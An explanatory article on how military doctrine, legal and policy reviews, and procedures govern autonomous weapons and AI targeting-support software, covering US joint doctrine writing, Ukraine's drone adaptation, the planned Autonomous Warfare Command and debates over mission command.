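# Military doctrine and the review of autonomous weapons and machine recommendations

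## What doctrine is and where machines enter it

Military doctrine is the set of published principles and procedures that an armed force uses to teach its members how to operate. It ranges from broad guidance, such as how an army and an air force should plan a campaign together, to narrow procedures, such as which checks a staff must complete before an aircraft may strike a moving truck. Officers learn doctrine in their training, headquarters organize their work around it, and allies share it so that their units can fight together.

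Two kinds of machine now complicate doctrine. Some weapons, once a person has activated them, can select and attack a target that nobody chose beforehand. Other systems sift sensor data and recommend targets or plans to the people who decide. Doctrine affects the lawful use of both. Before a force fields a new weapon, lawyers assess it based on how the force expects to use it, and doctrine describes much of that use. Once the weapon or software is in service, commanders handle its output using the procedures they learned.

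### Doctrine, policy, rules of engagement and procedures

The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* describes doctrine as ideas ratified by the whole institution rather than dictated by one commander, and as the service's belief about the best way to do things "based on the evidence to date". New evidence can therefore change it. Doctrine also does not bind commanders the way an order does. According to a notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, US joint doctrine, which covers services acting together, has been "official advice" since January 2019, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". One example of joint doctrine is the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual that takes a staff step by step from detecting a target to assessing the damage.

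Policy leaves a commander much less discretion than doctrine does. It sets what the force may acquire and do, and on whose authority. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement, in cases of urgent military need.

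Rules of engagement are orders on when and how force may be used in a given operation. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers, reproduces the official definition, which describes them as directives from a competent authority that set the circumstances and limits under which forces start or continue to fight. For example, a rule might forbid crews in one operation to fire on small boats unless the boats show hostile intent. The US standing rules are classified secret, so outsiders can often read how the military teaches its people to use a weapon but not the orders that restrain them in a particular war.

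Tactics, techniques and procedures are the detailed methods units use to carry out doctrine. One example is *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) from ALSSA, a US centre that writes shared procedures for the services. The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force each list it under their own number. Tactics, techniques and procedures differ from doctrine mostly in their level of detail, and the official definition of joint doctrine that the U.S. Air Force cites allows doctrine to include them.

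### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and "any tank of this model" is too general.

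The Congressional Research Service points out that these definitions depend on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. It matches them to three phrases common in public debate: a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. Under these definitions, autonomous weapons have long existed. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines among the weapons that fit the wording, although the US directive expressly excludes mines. They think the definition is too broad for most purposes, but narrower ones also have problems. The United Kingdom once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that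 it could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely matches the American one.

A weapon's category depends on the operator's role, so it can also depend on procedures. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to maximize the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator chose. If the operator fires the same missile into a crowded stretch of sea without those procedures, the missile in effect selects the target.

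A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Early ones ran on decision trees that experts built by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from data, which makes them more flexible but harder to inspect. Some process intelligence. MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and other feeds, detects and tracks objects, and alerts staff when conditions they have set are met. Others nominate targets. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system ranks people by the threat they seem to pose.

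### Where each one acts in a targeting cycle

Under the 2018 edition of the Department of Defense targeting manual, a target that nobody had planned to attack, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher, goes through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned targets go through the same steps, but for them the steps mostly confirm decisions already made.

In the find step, sensors pick up something that may be worth attacking. Staff decide whether to treat it as a potential target, keep looking, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, they use more sensors to confirm what the object is, locate it precisely and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, sensors keep the object in view. If they lose it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step.

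The decision to attack falls in the fourth step, called "target". Staff first validate the launcher by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate collateral damage, match weapons to the target and put forward options, and someone with the authority approves or refuses an attack. In the engage step, the order goes to a crew or unit, and identification continues during the attack in case the situation changes. The assess step gives a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it did, and may lead to a second strike.

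The three kinds of machine enter this sequence at different points.

| Machine | What it does in the cycle | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | Detects, identifies and tracks objects; may rank targets or propose options in the target step; may help to assess damage | On accepting each output, and above all at approval in the target step |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Homes in on the chosen target in the engage step; may also cue or track targets beforehand | On selecting the individual target or specific group |
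| Autonomous weapon | After activation, finds, selects and engages targets by itself | On activating it, for a given area, period and kind of target; a supervisor may also be able to stop it |

With an autonomous weapon, a person still decides, but earlier and in more general terms. Whoever activates it approves attacks on launchers of a certain kind, in a certain area, for a certain time, and may never see the particular launcher that is hit. The checks that belong to the target step have to happen in advance, for a class of possible attacks. This is why the Department of Defense requires such weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request more input from the operator.

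Decision-support software does not change who approves a strike. US commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* rely on this point to distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is real but weaker than it sounds, because an officer who approves a strike from a ranked list is choosing among options the software selected, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Wood and colleagues worry that target recommendations in particular let people hand the most serious judgement in the process to software while formally keeping it themselves.

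### What the law asks before an attack

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* states explicitly that in an armed conflict a legal assessment must come before any engagement, whatever list the target is on. Calling something a "target" therefore doesn't mean that an attack on it is legally approved. The assessment rests largely on three duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only lawful targets, such as enemy fighters and objects of military use, and never civilians or their homes as such. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon or a time when fewer civilians are nearby, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

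Suppose a power station supplies both an air-defence headquarters and a town. Under NATO doctrine, the commander first applies the distinction test to this dual-use object, asking whether it is a military objective. If it is, the commander then applies the proportionality test, weighing the town's loss of power and the effects on whatever depends on it. The commander must decide in good faith on the information available at the time. More and more of that information comes from software, so a machine with no weapon attached can affect whether an attack is lawful.

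Proportionality in particular depends on when and where an attack happens, so nobody can settle it for every future attack while a weapon is still in development. Reviewers can examine in advance whether the weapon can be used lawfully, and under what limits.

### Three processes called "review"

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, separate three processes that people often run together.

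A legal review assesses whether a weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct such reviews. The United States has conducted them as a matter of policy since 1974.

In a policy review, senior officials decide whether they are content for the force to have the weapon, given national policy. The US version is the approval under Directive 3000.09. It applies to fewer weapons than legal review does. For example, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of supervised defensive system from this approval, but requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

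Test and evaluation is the engineering work of establishing what the weapon can do, how often it fails and under what conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive it. It is not itself an approval, but the other two processes depend on its results. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, US officials must verify that the legal review is complete and that testing has assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions.

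A weapon can pass one of these and fail another. A lawful weapon may violate policy, and a reliable one may be unlawful in the role its buyers intend. All three are harder to complete in time when software changes quickly. Wood and Hamilton observe that the testing required for a review can take longer than developing the next version.

### From doctrine to review to commander

A reviewer has to judge a weapon by its expected use, meaning the normal way the force intends to use it, because the same missile may be unobjectionable against warships on the open sea and unlawful against vehicles in a city. Doctrine and the procedures beneath it describe much of that expected use. The reviewer may attach conditions, for example that crews use the weapon only away from towns. Doctrine and training then have to communicate those conditions to a commander who may never have seen the review.

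Directive 3000.09 contains most of this chain. In it, the Department of Defense requires the services to develop doctrine, procedures and training along with the weapon. Before fielding, the approving officials review these and the hardware, and verify that together they allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Commanders must then use the weapon consistently with its testing, doctrine, operator training and approval. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new approval if its intended missions, surroundings or targets come to differ substantially from those the officials approved.

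A change in doctrine can therefore undo the basis of a review even if the weapon itself does not change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a weapon whose classification depends heavily on procedure. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. By that account, the drones operate as semi-autonomous weapons, both by design and by standard operating procedure. Suppose a new manual told operators only to watch and to step in if something went wrong. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon, even with no change to the airframe, and a legal review that had assumed a human would choose each target would no longer describe how the drone was used.

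Smaller changes are harder to catch. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The US definitions leave unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. Until the definitions are clearer, whoever writes the procedures will decide, and that person may not see it as a question for the reviewers.

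A reviewer's condition is meant to hold every time, but US joint doctrine is advice from which a commander may depart. If a condition appears only in a doctrine manual, a commander could depart from it without knowing that the weapon's approval depended on it. The Department of Defense reduces this risk for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by ordering commanders to follow the relevant doctrine. The order does not cover systems that are not weapon systems, which may include much of the software that recommends targets.

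## How armed forces write doctrine and what they have changed for autonomy

Doctrine needs many approvals and usually takes a long time to write, because the whole force is supposed to accept it. Drones and targeting software change much faster. The United States has tried to speed up the writing, and it is also building a command for autonomous warfare that has no published doctrine of its own yet.

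### From lesson to manual

The United States publishes its rules for writing joint doctrine. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), in force since 13 November 2025, writers work from "extant capabilities", meaning equipment and units that already exist. They also draw on lessons that the force has validated in operations, exercises and experiments. An untested idea about a future weapon is a concept, and it must be validated before writers may base doctrine on it.

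When a force meets a problem that no manual covers, a service or regional command may propose a joint doctrine note, a provisional text that takes about 100 days to produce. The note is neither authoritative nor approved doctrine. Staff review it every year and may move its content into a manual or withdraw it.

A full revision of a manual nominally takes 300 days. Before that period begins, staff compare the current edition with recent operations, exercises and plans, and decide what has to change. They circulate a plan of work for 28 days of comment, and a writing team then has 90 days to produce a draft. Debate over the draft takes about another 120 days. The services, the commands and the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, get 60 days to comment, and a working group reviews the serious objections. An objection counts as critical only if a general, an admiral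 or a civilian of equal rank backs it in writing. The group settles most disputes by consensus, but any voting member can demand a formal vote, and the losing side can appeal, ultimately to the Joint Chiefs.

The Chairman's lawyers then check the manual's text. This check is separate from the legal review of any weapon. The other approvals depend on the kind of text.

| Text | Nominal time | Who approves and signs | Standing |
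|---|---|---|---|
| Joint doctrine note | 100 days | An officer of colonel's rank or a civilian equivalent approves; the Joint Staff's director for joint force development signs | Provisional, not authoritative |
| New or revised manual | 300 days | The head of the sponsoring Joint Staff directorate approves; the director for joint force development signs for the Chairman | Authoritative |
| Limited change to a manual | 100 days | A general or equivalent reviews; the director for joint force development approves | Authoritative |
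| Urgent change | About six weeks, adding up the deadlines for each step | The director for joint force development or a deputy approves | Authoritative |

Urgent changes address dangers to personnel, limitations that hurt operations, and fast-moving priorities or guidance from senior leaders. A newly discovered failure in a target-recognition system could plausibly qualify. The Chairman personally signs very little doctrine, mainly the first volume of the manual at the top of the hierarchy.

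Published doctrine then shapes training through a list of joint tasks that commands use to plan training and report their readiness. Each task cites a manual as its main source, and writers may not casually delete a paragraph that supports a task. These links help new doctrine reach units, but they also make old paragraphs somewhat harder to remove.

Teams that write joint manuals have standard instructions to minimize "directive terms such as must, shall, and will". This makes it awkward even to word a weapon reviewer's condition that allows no exceptions.

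The times in the table are plans. *Army Doctrine Writers Embrace AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the US Army has traditionally taken years to write doctrine and that its writers now use digital tools, some of them with AI, to shorten the work. The joint targeting manual has also taken years to revise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) replaced an edition from January 2013, and the next publicly known revision came in April 2026, more than seven years later. The 300-day and 100-day tracks date only from November 2025, so it is too early to know whether staffs can keep to them.

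### What the texts say about AI and autonomy

The U.S. Air Force has a text specifically on AI, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). A doctrine note ranks below a full doctrine publication, so it is better evidence of the service's thinking than of settled practice. The latest version is dated 8 April 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for targeting and battlefield information, a permanent programme with its own funding. By then every US regional command was already using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

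The revised joint targeting manual came a month after the Maven decision. It should be authoritative, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public knows it only through news reports. Bloomberg reported on internal documents it had seen in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays that report and describes the revision as opening the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives more detail. By its account, humans initiate action under the current rules, and the revision considers possibly moving later to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. The reasons given are the speed of future war and rivals' progress with AI. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revision the result of several years of study.

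*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, says the doctrine has already moved people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The reported wording does not support that, because it separates the current rule from a possible later change. Even a Russian state outlet, which had little reason to favor the Pentagon, kept that distinction.

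The passage about AI-initiated action seems to belong in a "futures chapter", which the Joint Chiefs introduced in November 2025 so that manuals could discuss changes that have not happened yet. If it appears there, it gives commanders no instructions for today. Either way, a manual cannot replace the reviews that an autonomous weapon needs.

The passage still matters because it shows where the writers expect practice to go. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of AI in military decisions, quotes him at the start. A human could perhaps keep the final decision over an attack that a machine had initiated, if the human had time to refuse. But Cooper's promise is stronger than the passage supports, because the passage provides for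 machines initiating attacks.

Most of NATO's and Britain's language on human responsibility for AI is in their policies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", alongside a British defence directive of November 2024, which calls for "appropriate human oversight".

European forces are planning for far more targets. A European general told researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that he wanted to identify 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds. Even if staff took only a tenth of them forward for attack, they would have less than five minutes for each legal assessment that NATO doctrine requires, unless they worked on many at once. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends that allies align their targeting procedures and develop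 clear frameworks for human control in automated targeting. Britain has made better targeting central to its modernization. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting* for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticizes Britain's plans over human control and the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. If Overton is right about the records, British doctrine writers will have few lessons about civilian harm.

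China's authoritative texts are harder to obtain. Chinese military authors write a lot about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. They present it as the successor to "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and data. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper mentions intelligentized warfare only briefly, as "on the horizon". In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued a trial outline for joint operations but did not publish the full text. Most of what foreign analysts quote comes from military newspapers, journals and academy textbooks. A textbook carries more weight than a newspaper essay because the academies teach officers from it, but neither is an operating manual for a brigade. An essay about drone swarms in the army's newspaper is good evidence that some officers are thinking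 about swarms, but not that units train with them.

Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026), a West Point publication, covers AI and command, Ukrainian innovation and the changing work of the controllers who direct air strikes from the ground. Its editors warn that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability". Officers may well read it more closely than they read a manual, but it is discussion and does not commit the US Army to anything.

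### Ukraine changes its tactics first

Ukraine has adapted faster than any of these processes would allow. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of its software. In 2016 volunteers drew up a digital map so that soldiers in the Donbas region could see what was in front of them. The map became Delta, the software Ukrainian forces now use to share a picture of the battlefield. Developers added functions as units asked for them: keeping friendly drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, streaming video with AI analysis, and sending secure messages. Delta takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Developers made it compatible with NATO data standards and older artillery systems only after it was working.

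Military units changed along with the software. CSIS reports that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine uses around 400 types and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone through its camera, but a typical mission with one such drone needs three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military.

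Volunteers, programmers and frontline units made these changes, and commanders spread what worked. CSIS's account does not attribute any of the changes to a manual. Russia has changed in much the same way. It has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old project for a grand command network in favour of tools developed in response to requests from the front, and it is now building its own counterpart to Delta. It is hard to tell from outside whether either side has written the new tactics into doctrine after adopting them, because armies at war rarely publish their manuals.

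These changes challenge some old principles of war, including mass, which means concentrating overwhelming combat power at the decisive place and time. Armies used to achieve mass with large formations and heavy guns, but Ukraine and Russia now achieve much of it with cheap machines. In October 2025 Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, nearly 24 drones for each missile. These figures measure activity rather than damage, because a drone carries a much smaller warhead than most missiles and a count of strike missions does not show how many of them destroyed anything. The figures do show that armies can again afford large numbers of weapons, which changes how they achieve mass but is not a reason to drop the principle.

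The principle of concentration, gathering troops and vehicles in one place before an attack, holds up less well. If the enemy combines reports from drones, satellites and civilians into one shared picture, it is likely to spot a column of vehicles still assembling and can reach it with drones within minutes. The natural response is to spread the troops out but concentrate their strikes. CSIS's figures on sensors and drone strikes support this only indirectly, and CSIS does not compare the results of dispersed and concentrated attacks.

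Protection traditionally meant armour, fortification and air cover for the people doing the fighting. CSIS argues for moving the people back and sending machines forward. Its main example is the effort to rescue the two-person crew of a US F-15E that went down over Iran on 2 April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. The case shows how much it can take to recover a crew, but one rescue is weak evidence of the average. Drone crews also need protection, because they work in small teams near the front and the enemy hunts them.

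So far this adaptation has relied mostly on remote control, and most drones fall or drift off course when they lose the radio link. CSIS finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can be given a goal and carry out the whole mission alone. It says Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the V2U is still being tested in combat. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance, however, are already routine in Ukraine.

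### Who controls fires

Armies have usually kept control of artillery and air strikes in a few headquarters because heavy weapons were scarce and a central staff could set priorities and avoid hitting its own side. Machines create pressure to change this arrangement in two directions.

Software reduces the staff needed for central control. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that several years ago the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps demonstrated that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the comparison is sound, one headquarters can now handle many more strikes. But it compares a staff fighting a war with a team demonstrating its software. The figures also don't show whether the smaller team picked its targets as accurately or had time to question the software.

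Poor communication makes central control harder. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. A headquarters cannot approve each strike by a unit it cannot reach. It can delegate approval to the people on the spot, which armies already know how to do under mission command, or it can give the weapon more freedom. Giving the weapon more freedom could turn it from semi-autonomous to autonomous and trigger the reviews that autonomous weapons require.

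American forces have built their networks mostly from the top down. CSIS contrasts Ukraine's Delta with the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors and weapons, which the department describes as "a concept, architecture, and approach". Each service has built its own version beside or on top of Maven. CSIS thinks much of this effort goes into making old systems exchange data, whereas Ukraine could start from scratch. It wants the military to include the software and new forms of autonomy in training from the beginning, so that doctrine and tactics develop with the technology rather than years later.

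### A new command before a new doctrine

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, alongside those for regions such as the Pacific and for functions such as special operations (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is also meant to have "service-like authorities", which are powers, such as procurement, that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Hegseth's stated reason was that the technology is advancing faster than the department can acquire it. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in the speech (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will set up a component command under the new headquarters (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth,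 service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The team building the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth.

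On 30 November they set deadlines in a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Guidance to the joint force and instructions to the services on robotics career fields were due by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the new authorities are due by the end of the year, and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, when it can start doing its job, by 1 October 2027.

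A new combatant command with these powers needs authorization in law, which Congress has not yet given. Hegseth has told the project team to work with Congress to get it. West and Strasiser wrote that if the legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let some of the work begin, but Hegseth can only delegate powers he already has.

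The Pentagon also moved early on funding. It set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS reports that it then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a smaller headquarters under an existing command, but five months later he announced a full combatant command.

The public record shows more progress on organization than on doctrine. The approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly, and by "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The mission is mostly to equip the force. None of the milestones that Vincent reports is a doctrine publication. A new joint manual nominally takes 300 days, so the Joint Staff would have to start one by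 5 December 2026 to finish by the command's target date. A doctrine note would be quicker, but it would not be authoritative.

This order of events is reasonable, because doctrine is supposed to record lessons that a force has validated, and somebody has to use the weapons before there are any lessons. Ukraine built the units and the software first and benefited from doing so. But Ukrainian units learned from combat every day, while a peacetime headquarters has to learn from exercises, which include jamming and enemy fire only if the organizers simulate them convincingly. A command whose mission is to buy at scale may also sign contracts that settle many questions of use before doctrine writers have considered them.

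For individual weapons the gap should be smaller, because Directive 3000.09 ties doctrine to each weapon's development. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so the policy may now change faster than the manuals that depend on it. The larger gap is in how the services use their machines together. CSIS wants software that would let an Army reconnaissance drone cue a Navy loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target, if the munition is closer. A joint procedure for that would have to state which operator selects the target. If neither does, the munition is no longer semi-autonomous, even if each service's manual still calls it that.

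## The dispute over command when machines plan and act

Every armed force has to decide how far down the chain of command to delegate the choice of targets. Western armies have an established approach to delegating to human subordinates, called mission command. Officers and scholars disagree about whether this approach can still work when software drafts plans and weapons select their own targets.

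### How mission command works

Mission command means stating the aim and leaving subordinates to choose how to reach it. It comes from 19th-century Prussia, whose armies had grown too large and spread out for one general to direct. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought commanders who constantly stepped in gained little and soon took on more of their subordinates' work than they could finish.

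The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine, *Mission Command*, starts from a similar premise, that nobody knows enough to make every important decision in a battle or could keep up with them all. The commander therefore writes a short statement of intent, giving the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Orders set the result each unit must achieve and leave the method to its leader.

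Subordinates have a duty to use this freedom. If the plan no longer fits the situation and a lieutenant can't reach headquarters, the lieutenant must depart from the orders and act within the commander's intent, after considering whether this would disrupt other units. In July 1943 high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and the most alarmed German reports put their numbers at ten times the actual figure.

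Commanders can delegate authority this way, but they remain responsible for what the lieutenant does with it, and the lieutenant answers to them for its use. So the commander has to know how competent the lieutenant is, and the lieutenant has to trust the commander to support a sound decision that turns out badly. Armies don't always manage this. Before the 2019 revision, General Townsend of the US Army said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

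### Up to headquarters or down to the platoon

If Prussian generals delegated because they couldn't see the battle or reach their units in time, a headquarters that can do both has less reason to delegate. Robert Bateman made roughly this prediction in the magazine *ARMOR* in 1996, writing that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes him and says that senior officers with an AI-assisted picture of the whole battlefield may now be tempted to direct every small action themselves.

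The best argument for centralizing command is coordination. An attack may need aircraft, jamming, satellites and a cyber operation at the same moment, and no junior officer controls all of them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's trials of planning software, says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action. He wants computers to work through all the combinations so that staff can give the right commander a better set of options.

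Defenders of mission command answer that the picture contains only what sensors detect, and only while the links work. The French Army has found that "centralising digital tools" can slow or discourage initiative among subordinates. This argument is strongest when the enemy can jam communications. Against a weaker enemy, headquarters may well see enough to run small actions. Even then, junior leaders who never make decisions in ordinary operations will be poorly prepared to make them when the links fail.

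The Defence Horizon Journal article favours using AI to strengthen junior leaders. Software that runs on a unit's own devices could analyse sensor data and suggest options without a link to headquarters, so a small unit could decide and act before the enemy. According to the article, Western armies are well placed for this because they have long encouraged subordinates to decide for themselves.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that people at the front would have to decide how an AI system can serve the mission, judge whether the data behind its predictions are reliable, and reprogram it when something unforeseen happens. They describe a corporal who could do this as both "a Clausewitzian genius" and "a talented hacker", and few armies could train many such soldiers.

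This kind of decentralization may also be partly an illusion. Even the Defence Horizon Journal article expects junior leaders to follow recommendations without much scrutiny, especially when time is short. If every platoon does that with the same software, the people who built and tuned it, who may be civilians, largely make the decisions that lieutenants appear to make alone. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, warn that armed forces increasingly depend on commercial suppliers for models whose reasoning officers can't inspect. They recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to act responsibly on its output.

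Software can move authority up or down the chain of command. Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. One army could use a planning system that sends decisions up to a corps headquarters and a recognition program that lets a platoon fight without that headquarters. The effect on command depends on who gets the data and who may approve an attack.

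### Whose will an autonomous weapon carries out

The US rule that autonomous weapons must operate within the time and area the commander intends treats them as an extension of the commander's will. A good argument for this view is that people panic, misunderstand orders and sometimes break the law, whereas a weapon that works properly attacks what its settings allow. The Defence Horizon Journal article supports human oversight of such weapons, but it concedes that superiors and subordinates were at cross purposes long before there were machines.

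The objection is that the weapon follows only the part of the commander's will that somebody turned into settings. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that machines don't understand why their predictions matter, or when they stop mattering. If something happens that the commander never considered, the weapon may still attack, with a result nobody wanted. On this view, the machine has then replaced the commander's will when that will was most needed.

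Both descriptions can be true of the same weapon. An interceptor that a ship's captain switches on for ten minutes against incoming missiles does roughly what the captain would do, only faster. A weapon that searches a busy road for two days will encounter many situations that nobody foresaw. The Defence Horizon Journal article suggests ways to narrow the gap, including giving people a way to intervene and setting criteria for calling off an attack.

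### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay offer the most useful framework for this dispute. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to infer what is missing, such as whether a shape under netting is a tank. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much danger to one's own troops is acceptable to spare a village.

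Their argument comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so armies will make many more predictions, and each one is useful only if somebody has decided what to do about it. Demand for human judgement therefore rises. How far a machine can replace people depends on the data and on how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
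|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Machines are risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

War tends to involve poor data and hard judgements, and a clever enemy will try to change the problem that a machine has learned to solve. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

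The framework explains why authority can move up or down the chain of command. If a commander can define in advance when to act, one judgement covers many cases, so there is a strong incentive to make it at the top. If the cases vary too much for that, someone, usually further down, has to judge each one.

Planning software makes the distinction harder to maintain. A program that ranks plans has to weigh risk against fuel and time, so its ranking already includes judgements about what matters. As Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply, a person still chose the weights or the examples the program learned from, but that person may have chosen them months earlier, in an office, for every operation at once. They acknowledge that "who makes the motivating judgments and when" is an open question.

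### A crossing with the radios jammed

Suppose a brigade plans to withdraw over a bridge at dawn. US Army doctrine calls for tighter central control of a river crossing than of a pursuit, because many units have to move in sequence. A lieutenant's platoon holds the bridge from midnight with a battery of autonomous weapons. The brigade commander has activated them against armoured vehicles on a two-kilometre strip of the far bank until 6 a.m., when the brigade is due. The stated intent is to keep the bridge open for the brigade. At 2 a.m. jamming cuts the platoon off. At 3 a.m. the brigade's first vehicles reach the strip, three hours early, among tractors carrying families fleeing the fighting.

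The lieutenant knows why the weapons are there and can see that firing on the brigade would defeat the purpose, while the weapons have only a target type, an area and a time. Software that can read the commander's paragraph of intent might reach the same conclusion as the lieutenant. But the commander would need to know how reliably it did so when the enemy was trying to deceive it, and would have no years of shared training on which to base that judgment.

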